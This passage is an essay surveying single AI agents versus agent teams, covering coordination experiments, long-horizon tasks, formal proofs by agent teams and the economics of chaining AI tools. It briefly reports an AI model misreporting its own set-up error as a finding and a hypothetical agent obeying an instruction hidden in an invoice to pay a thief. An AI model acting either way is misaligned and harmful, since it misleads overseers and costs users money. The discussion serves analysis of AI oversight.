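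Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so most groups did worse than chance, as the student groups had. The Mythos 5 results show that a better model can recover most of the loss. But even the best groups did worse than one agent that had read everything, although the agents exchanged only a handful of facts in plain language, which is about as easy as a hand-off between agents can be.

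### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Agents often have no common task at all, because each works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, which served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. They built 77 scenarios of four kinds and used models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The coordinator did better in all four:

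- Researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%.
- Programmers needed fixes accepted before a release deadline. The coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible result and the team 81%.
- Patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, the coordinator found a suitable appointment for 85% and the team for 70%.
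- People placed a joint food order or booked a trip together. The coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the shared computing budget, no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs mattered most, and many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the joint orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent paid without having read it.

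Missing information was less often the problem at the clinic. In 80% of the Opus 5 team's failures on patients with scattered facts, at least one agent eventually had every relevant fact. The agents often booked these patients on a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. Messaging sometimes made results worse. Opus 5 agents that could read the shared patient notes succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't message each other and 70% when they could.

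Simple changes closed much of the gap. Claude teams of four or eight beat the coordinator on the shared budget when they had a lead that ranked jobs by value. At the clinic, the Opus 5 team rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on facts from other callers and book before ending the call. Of the joint orders that had failed with Opus 5, 73% came out right on a second attempt when software stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this check.

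The coordinator's scores come from runs without the extra instructions, so Paliskara and colleagues haven't shown that a team can beat an equally well-instructed coordinator. Their results still help the case for loosely coupled systems, because better rules and interfaces recovered most of what separate agents had lost. But each remedy suited one kind of problem, and somebody first had to discover what was going wrong. A coordinator avoided many of these failures from the start, though rival firms, or patients who want privacy, may not be willing to share one.

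### The cost of a team, and training for teamwork

According to Anthropic's guide, teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The agents have to read the same background, message each other to coordinate and summarise their results for one another. Some of the company's customers spent months building elaborate teams and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well.

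The extra tokens a team uses can be worthwhile. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends helpers to search the web. On Anthropic's own test, it did 90% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many such gains to the additional tokens, but argues that a single agent couldn't have used that many well in one working memory. So comparisons that give both the same number of tokens show which is more efficient, but they can miss cases where a team reaches a standard that a single agent couldn't reach even with more tokens. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and newer models can use a long memory better, which reduces this advantage.

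Epoch AI also expects developers to train agents to decide for themselves when to start helpers, how to divide a job and what to tell each other. Claude Research instead relied on written instructions that fixed each helper's role and how many helpers to start. Developers made a similar change when they trained models to think step by step without being told to. If Epoch AI is right, experiments on agents without this training would underestimate what teams can do.

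Sonnet 5's success with shared code and Mythos 5's success with scattered facts are consistent with this prediction, although Anthropic doesn't say whether either model was specially trained for teamwork. The teams in *Worse Together* used models released about a year after Epoch AI's article but still needed outside help to match a coordinator.

Such training would also make teams more integrated, because the agents would share end-to-end training even if they kept separate memories and communicated only in text. Their success would show that a system can work without a single memory, but it wouldn't show that shared training is unnecessary. Epoch AI's forecast covers agents from the same provider or working for the same user, and is much less certain about agents from different companies with competing interests.

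## Does long work need one agent that persists?

Most of the tasks in these comparisons were short. A long project seems to need one mind that remembers the aim and notices when the plan is failing. Suppose a company spends six months moving its accounts to new software. In the second week, somebody finds that the warehouse used to give old product codes to new products. In the fourth month, the stock totals come out wrong, and only a worker who remembers the reused codes will see why. That worker might also realise that the company should have cleaned its old data first, even though every step so far has gone as planned. A series of agents that each did one step wouldn't remember the codes or have any reason to question the plan.

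Ngo used a version of this argument against Drexler's proposal for AI services. Shah answered that one system could make the plan and another could carry it out. Only the plan would then have to persist. Whether this works depends on how well a written record can replace an agent's memory.

### How long a single agent can work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates success to the human time. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and computer security.

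In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. The best single agents therefore seem able to do tasks that take a person about two working days, and METR needs longer tasks to find out how much more they can do.

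METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. So its time horizons are a good measure of performance on the kind of work for which a persisting agent should matter most.

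METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and then chooses a scaffold that suits it, which may be a simple loop or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. Each time horizon therefore measures a model together with a scaffold, and the published figures don't separate their contributions.

### Small steps and many votes

Any worker that makes mistakes has trouble with long jobs. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p* and one mistake ruins the job, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a job of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Remembering the aim won't prevent this, since a persistent agent can make mistakes as easily as one that doesn't persist.

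Repeating each step helps. If three copies try it and the majority answer wins, the step comes out right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* at 99%, this is 99.97%, and the job of 100 steps succeeds about 97% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a program can compare the answers and that the copies fail independently. If one step in 1,000 misleads every copy, the 97% falls to about 88%, and extra votes won't recover the difference. METR's results suggest that failures often do repeat. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time overall on tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded on around a third of those tasks, had mixed results on some, and always failed on around another third, where voting wouldn't help.

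In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found that the assumptions held well for the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, a little over a million. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely as the number grew.

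Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. It then passed the new position from the winning answer to the next call, and all the moves it chose were correct.

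If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each agent gets a step right 99% of the time and the system accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead, a million-step job has a 36% chance of success. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the job's length. But the agents have to vote on every step. If each agent made 1,000 moves before a vote, only one answer in 23,000 would get every move right, so agents would almost never agree on a correct one.

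The process ran for a million steps, though no agent lasted for more than one. But the puzzle was unusually easy to divide. The prompt contained the whole strategy, so no agent had to plan. The positions of the 20 disks and the previous move contained all the history an agent needed. Each step had one right answer, which a program could recognise by an exact match, and the researchers knew in advance what counted as a step. Errors were also nearly independent. When the model attempted the same 10,000 sample steps twice, it got no step wrong both times, though one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

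Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test how reliably models carry out a plan, separately from whether they can find one. A short conventional program would also solve the puzzle. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the agents would have carried it out a million times without anyone noticing, which is the danger described in the argument for a single mind.

Researchers had already tested a harder version of the idea on people. Ought, an American non-profit, used the term *factored cognition* for solving a difficult problem through small contributions from people who each see little of it. In its relay programming experiments, each volunteer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left the code and some notes for the next. In an experiment that Ought published in 2020, participants each judged a single step of an argument about a film review, without seeing the review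 or the other steps. They exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed so often that Ought considered the method brittle even for short arguments. Voting is much less useful when people can't agree on what makes a step right.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best evidence on longer work comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, including every step a human reader would take for granted. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do this in 2024 and expected it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished a formal proof in 11 days.

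The agents' first attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, they made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic. According to DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind Prove2Me, the platform's main component is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

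The agents put Fermat's Last Theorem at the top of the tree. An agent that couldn't prove a statement directly could split it into smaller statements that together implied it, and other agents could prove those or split them again. Any agent could look up which unproved statements were ready for work. Each statement had a description in ordinary English, so agents could search for results to reuse. The platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made checking faster and let many agents work at once without editing the same file.

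An agent whose working memory had filled up could therefore learn from the graph what the team had proved and what to do next. By the end, the proof contained 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, and the agents had written roughly six billion tokens. Anthropic attributes the turnaround to the change of platform. Although this wasn't a controlled comparison, it is better evidence than METR's figures that scaffolds matter on long projects.

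The agents also noticed when parts of the plan were failing, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent showed another that its planned route relied on a false claim, and the second agent abandoned it. On the fourth day, an agent checked a lemma that another agent expected to take a few days, and found that the proof needed a theorem by Kenneth Ribet that the agents expected to take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but the agents finished it that evening.

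Different agents made these corrections by inspecting one another's work. If the strongest version of the argument for a single mind were right, a divided team couldn't have done that. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so we can't tell from them how often a bad plan wasted days before anyone noticed. But the whole proof took 11 days, so such delays can't have been very long.

### A thousand agents and a database

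*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second proof, which 1,000 agents produced that November without Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. They used a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

The scaffold was simpler. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of resources at about 100 agents. The agents submitted proofs to a shared code repository and used an ordinary SQL database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. One agent was told to lead and to divide the problem among the other 999. The team got no other instructions on how to organise itself, and none on how to prove the theorem.

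But Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it), the definitions those statements used, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof. It also supplied 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The 60 statements gave the agents an outline of the plan, which the first team had to build in its graph. The team also had a newer model, so its faster result doesn't show that a database is better than a graph, but it does show that agents can keep track of a large proof without a platform designed for the purpose.

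Each agent in the second run also did much less of the work. If "dozens" of agents means about 50, each agent in the first run wrote 120 million tokens on average, compared with about two million in the second. Most of the thousand agents needed to know very little about the whole project. The lead did have to keep going, but the scaffold also helped it do so by sending 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left, each encouraging it to continue.

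Large software projects can work in a similar way. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel. The job took nearly 2,000 separate sessions and cost $20,000, so an average session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines. The code remained after each session ended, and anyone could test it by compiling a program and running the result.

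### Is persistence part of the problem?

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, argue that long runs make a single agent less reliable. The agent loses sight of the whole proof, damages one part while repairing another, and judges its own output too confidently. Once it has drifted from the goal, it builds further work on the mistake and can't recover. They conclude that developers should keep each agent's mistakes from spreading instead of trying to make one agent infallible.

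Their system formalises research papers, which often lack the detailed plan that a textbook proof provides. All its lasting memory is in one shared file, the blueprint, which contains every statement in both Lean and ordinary mathematical prose. Four kinds of agent work on it:

- A planner reads the paper and writes the statements, leaving the proofs blank.
- A reviewer, which cannot edit the file, checks that the main theorems say what the paper meant.
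- Workers each prove one statement whose prerequisites are already done, and can change only a small region around it.
- A repairer fixes problems that affect several statements at once.

An ordinary program tests every proposed change and rejects any that breaks the file or leaves the prose and the Lean version with different dependencies between results. The agents can change the plan as they work by splitting a statement that is too large or correcting one that is wrong.

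In three runs, the system formalised all seven target theorems from two papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours, but it was a different product, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared file. Zhang and colleagues still show that agents with narrow roles can revise a plan when a shared record and a checker keep their work consistent.

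### A longer proof, with an error in it

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test because the published proof contained mistakes. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, from which every other finite group is built. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

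The human version of the proof is an example of long work done without a single mind. No one had been able to read all of it, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Mathematicians announced that it was complete in 1983, but they filled one remaining gap only in 2004, with a paper of 1,221 pages. So a large group can finish a project that no member fully understands, but it may wrongly believe for decades that it has finished.

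Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The initial blueprint given to the agents had 108 milestones and drew on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The agents worked through about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

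Following the plan exactly would have failed, because the work turned up 34 noteworthy points where the published argument needed changes. The most serious was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A step in a 1986 proof was false, and the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. The repair took a different route and used a new theorem. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the original classification, worked on it, and it built on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976.

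Lean was very useful for finding the error, because a proof that relies on a false step fails its check. Repairing the argument also took people who had known the subject for half a century. This is some support for the view that long work needs a persisting mind, though these people contributed deep knowledge of group theory rather than a memory of the previous three weeks.

### What people still supplied

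A person at Anthropic wrote the one-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem at the top of the tree. During the 11 days, people occasionally encouraged the agents or set a priority, as when Peng asked them to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The humans wrote no mathematics and no other Lean.

Earlier mathematicians supplied much more. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two existing formalisation projects. Ngo had warned that choosing the subtasks may be as hard as doing them, and here centuries of human work had already settled the largest choices. The agents still had to make the smaller ones as they turned an argument written for experts into almost 30,000 theorems, and the early failures show that this was not routine. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing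 about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do.

Agents have also found new proofs. In September 2026, up to 10,000 agents at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Lean checked the proof. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) says that groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning while researchers carried useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine likewise says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The agents did not need one of their number to oversee the whole project, but people did some of the overseeing.

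### Work that nothing can check

Automatic checking keeps mistakes from accumulating over a long task. If agents proved each of the 29,511 theorems with 99.99% reliability and nobody checked the results, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 5%. With Lean checking each proof, an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten can keep trying until a proof passes, which takes ten attempts on average. The failed attempts take time, but this approach doesn't require votes or independent errors.

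Theorems are also unusually easy to hand off between agents. A formal statement contains every condition under which it holds, so an agent can use it without knowing how another agent proved it. The March sales total in the quarterly report, by contrast, was correct but still misled the writer, because it came without any mention of the bulk order.

Lean can't check whether a statement is the one people wanted, so Zhang and colleagues need a reviewer. But in a formal proof, only the final statement has to be right. A badly chosen intermediate statement wastes the agents' effort but can't lead them to a false conclusion. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in the standard Lean library.

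The company replacing its accounting software has some checks of this kind. A program can test whether the old and new totals agree, but not whether the new system suits its users or whether the project is still worth finishing. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when the grading covers the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. These findings come mostly from single agents, so a persisting agent has difficulty with such work too.

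A shared record could still help with the recycled product codes, but only if the agent that found them in the second week wrote them down and the agent facing the wrong stock totals in the fourth month thought to search for them. A persisting agent might make the connection without a search, as Inga remembers that the museum was crowded. But six months of work won't fit in the working memory of today's models, so that agent would also need notes, and it would have had to guess in the second week that the codes would matter.

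## Can separate AI tools automate whole jobs, or will firms join them up?

A company can also rely on its staff to remember the context. An accountant might use one AI tool to fetch the sales figures, another to reconcile them and a third to draft the commentary, while she remembers what the report is for and what was unusual about March. Even if AI tools can do every task in her job, that doesn't mean AI can do the whole job, because somebody still has to check each result and move it to the next tool. As the tools get faster, this checking and moving takes up a larger share of the day.

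### A job of ten tasks

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person 30 minutes, for a total of 300 minutes. A company buys a separate AI tool for each task. Each tool finishes in 5 minutes, and the worker then spends 10 minutes checking the result and transferring it. The job now takes 150 minutes, half as long as before, even though each tool is six times as fast as the worker. If the tools were joined so that results passed automatically from one task to the next, with one 10-minute check at the end, the job would take 60 minutes.

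| Arrangement | AI's time | Worker's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Ten separate tools | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Joined system | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Faster tools wouldn't close the gap. Even if AI did every task instantly, the separate tools would still take 100 minutes and the joined system 10. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took.

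"Joined" only means that no person has to check or carry the work between tasks. A joined system could still consist of ten models from ten companies, linked by a scaffold. The saving comes from shared control, so the models don't have to be trained together.

The 60-minute figure also depends on the AI making no mistakes. Suppose each task succeeds with probability *q*, the worker's checks catch every failure, and failed work has to be done again. With separate tools, the worker repeats only the task that failed, so the job takes 150/*q* minutes on average. The joined system has to repeat all ten tasks if any one fails, so it takes 60/*q*¹⁰ minutes. At 99% reliability per task, the averages are 152 and 66 minutes. At 90%, they are 167 and 172, so the separate tools are slightly quicker. A firm that cares only about its worker's time would prefer the joined system at any reliability above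 about 77%.

### When one weak step spoils the product

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which one bad step can ruin everything. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the simplest version, the value of the product is the quality of all the steps multiplied together:

*Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

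If nine of ten steps are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the product loses half its value. The model also implies that better machines make the remaining human work more valuable, a point that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes from the economist David Autor. If nine steps each have a quality of 0.9, raising the tenth from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 4% of the product's full value. If AI brings the other nine up to 0.99, the same improvement adds about 9%.

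*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. A worker has a fixed number of hours for all the tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can do the others more carefully. Suppose someone spends one hour on each of ten tasks, and the quality of a task rises with the square root of the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 67 minutes on each of the other nine, which together then contribute 1.6 times as much to the product's value. Ignoring its cost, the machine is worth having if it does its task at least about 62% as well as the worker did.

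A firm therefore can't decide about each task separately, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. They also find that workers' income can rise as long as some tasks remain for them. They conclude that exposure indices, which add up how much of a job AI could do task by task, overstate how many people will lose work. A job that is 90% exposed might pay better than before. This holds only while people still do some task that limits output, and the result can't be used to predict how long that will last.

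### One check for a whole chain

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study where firms place the human checks. They divide production into a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. The firm can also let AI do several consecutive steps and have the worker check only the last one. They call this a chain. If checking the last step takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the chain takes an average of

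*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

of the worker's time. A longer chain fails more often, but it needs no extra checks. As a result, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better.

In their example, the units are the worker's time:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with its check | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

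If each step is assigned separately, the worker does the first two and AI does the third, for a total cost of 35.4. The second step, for example, would cost 3.5/0.3, or about 12, with AI, compared with 6 by hand. But if AI does all three and the worker checks only the third, an attempt costs 4 and succeeds about 26% of the time, for an average cost of 15.6 per success. The gain comes from the first step, which AI does reliably but which is expensive to check by itself. AI also does the second step, even though it usually gets it wrong, because having a person do it would split the chain and the first step would then need its own check.

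The order of the work therefore matters as much as how much of it AI can do. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both under one check. If hard steps separate them, the firm uses no AI. Better AI may also change little for a while, then suddenly make it worthwhile for AI to do a much longer chain of steps. Demirer and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why new technologies often take years to raise productivity.

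They then looked for chains in data on how people use Anthropic's models at work. AI did neighbouring steps far more often than would happen by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the one whose neighbours it also did. Workflows used AI less when the steps suited to it were scattered. These patterns fit the theory but don't prove it, since a team that already uses AI for one step may be more willing to try it on the next. They also relied on a language model to work out the order of tasks in many occupations, although the results were consistent with those from business processes that practitioners had put in order.

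The theory depends heavily on the worker being able to tell from the last output whether anything went wrong earlier, in no more time than it takes to check the last step alone. This is often realistic for a computer program with good tests, but not for the company's quarterly report, because an accountant who read only the finished commentary couldn't tell that the bulk order was missing. Demirer and colleagues note that a small amount of extra checking for each step wouldn't change their argument. But an error that the worker can't see at the end is a different problem, because the attempt counts as a failure in the formula while the firm treats it as finished work.

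*Augment Engineering* (2026) argues for keeping a human check at every boundary between tools. These checks limit how much time AI can save, as Amdahl's law implies, but the paper accepts that limit because the checks catch errors before they spread. It also cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who handed all their work to AI gained some speed but became worse at understanding and debugging code. A worker who no longer does any of the steps may eventually be unable to do the final check.

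### Buying work or bringing it inside

A firm that wants fewer hand-offs can build a joined system, rent one, or keep buying separate services and link them. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked the more general question of why firms exist when people could buy every piece of work from one another. He answered that markets are costly to use, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and describe the work in a contract. An employer avoids much of this by hiring someone and telling them what to do, but a larger staff is harder to manage. A firm therefore grows until organising one more piece of work inside it costs as much as buying that work outside. Demirer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the boundaries between jobs, replacing the cost of contracts with the cost of hand-offs between workers.

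Coase's reasoning favours separate AI services when the buyer can describe the task fully and judge the result easily. Protein structure prediction fits this well, and many customers can share the cost of a good model. His reasoning favours a joined system when the work depends on private facts that nobody would think to put in a request, or when the request changes as the work goes on. Both are true of writing a commentary on a firm's accounts.

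A firm doesn't need to own a joined system, because it can rent one as easily as a narrow tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes one model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar and drafts emails. But after a year, such a system may hold most of the firm's notes and procedures, which would make it expensive to leave. Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's theory, warned that a supplier in this position can demand better terms for itself. A firm might keep separate tools for that reason alone, or store its notes in its own files, where any model can read them.

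AI could also make markets easier to use. An agent can compare a hundred suppliers in minutes, and standard protocols reduce the work of connecting to each one. So it isn't obvious whether AI will make firms rely more or less on outside services.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) expects the savings inside organisations to be much larger. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to agree on something, and 100 employees form 4,950. Many of these costs exist because people want different things. Managers monitor staff, departments hide problems and employees compete for promotion. Dai argues that if every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, almost all of these costs would disappear and firms could grow far beyond their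 present size. He suggests that some countries would put their whole economy under copies of one AI to outcompete those that didn't.

Dai's argument depends on AIs having shared goals, which he assumes developers can reliably produce. It also leaves out the difficulty of sharing information, which remains even when everyone wants the same thing. For example, most of Anthropic's groups of four agents chose wrongly when the facts were split among them, even though they had no conflicting interests. A firm staffed by copies of one model would need less monitoring and have less office politics, but it would still have to pass work between copies, and many of them would make the same mistakes.

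### Do tools turn into agents?

The worker who checks each result also approves it, and some people have wanted to keep that step for safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could and should be a tool rather than an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent also calculates which action would best meet some measure, but then carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and that a tool would be extraordinarily useful as well as much safer.

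Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, replied that Google Maps is an unusually easy case. Its makers know what counts as a good route, and a driver can see whether a suggestion is sensible. A system that planned a cure for a disease would have to weigh an enormous number of consequences, and no one could check the whole plan. Its advice would also affect the world through the people who read it. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion prompted by Karnofsky's proposal, gives the example of a medical system whose report is so frightening that it leads to the patient's death, which technically eliminates the disease. A commenter answered that this system is an agent, because a proper tool would work out its answer without optimising the effect of presenting it.

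Both men were mainly arguing about safety. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents in the market even if they were safer. If a share-trading program spends half of each decision waiting for a person, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions, and a rival with no person in the loop will win. People also want results more than advice. For example, a driver with good directions would still prefer not to have to drive.

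Gwern's best example is advanced chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human chose among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human members, sometimes through a misclick, and people now mostly prepare the openings. However, the result of a chess game is known within hours, whereas a firm that lets AI do the accounts without its accountant may not discover for years that this was a mistake.

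Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. He adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by only answering. This shows that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, but not that the difference is worth the extra cost or risk. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the distinction could also break down when someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal. The most capable resource available may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

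Developers have since done much of what Gwern predicted. They turned language models, which at first only answered questions, into agents that use computers, and customers paid for them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same commercial reason for building agents. But Gwern's argument is about autonomy, which doesn't require a single model. Ten narrow services that run one after another are an agent in his sense if no human has to approve the result before it is acted on.

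### What slows firms down

High prices can delay automation long after machines can do the work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Price is a much weaker obstacle for office work. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. In the ten-task example, cheaper AI lowers the cost of failed attempts but not of the worker's checks, which favours long chains.

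A firm also has to establish that a system is good enough before it stops checking every result. According to *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), the number of expert judgements this takes grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the system beats the firm's standard. If 400 judgements are enough when the system is four percentage points above the standard, it will take 1,600 at two points and 6,400 at one. A system that barely meets the standard may therefore be too expensive to certify, even though it is good enough to use. Better models can take on more of the work and also need fewer judgements to certify.

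Liability can favour either separate tools or a joined system. A named person's approval at each step makes it clear who was responsible for what, which a firm may want if a customer sues. But when ten suppliers each provide one step, they can blame one another for a bad result, whereas a firm that buys the whole system from one supplier has only one company to pursue. Security favours separation more clearly. A tool that can only read invoices limits the damage from a malicious one. A joined agent that also has access to the company's email and bank account could follow an instruction hidden in the invoice and pay a thief.

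Some customers will also want a person involved for its own sake. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) lists a preference for human-made products, along with regulation, among the reasons automation might raise economic growth less than its capabilities suggest. But human approval doesn't require separate tools. In the ten-task job, a firm could have a person check the payment and the customer's letter before they go out. At 10 minutes each, these checks would raise the total from 60 minutes to 80, still not much more than half the time ten separate tools take.

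### Trials on real work

If these arguments are right, firms will remove human hand-offs once AI is reliable enough. Epoch AI has tested how close AI is to that point by trying to automate its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get, and it had one attempt with no human help. This is the joined arrangement, since one agent does all the steps and a person looks only at the result.

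In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the points on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task. The models also wouldn't necessarily save 65% of an employee's time, since the points they missed may be the difficult ones. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgement.

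One failure is the kind that a single final check could miss. GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Somebody who read only the conclusions might have believed this, but a check of the set-up before the experiment ran could have caught the mistake, which was a single wrong number.

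*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second trial, in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two models are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. If the two trials are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in roughly a month. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, a well-defined job of the kind firms already outsource.

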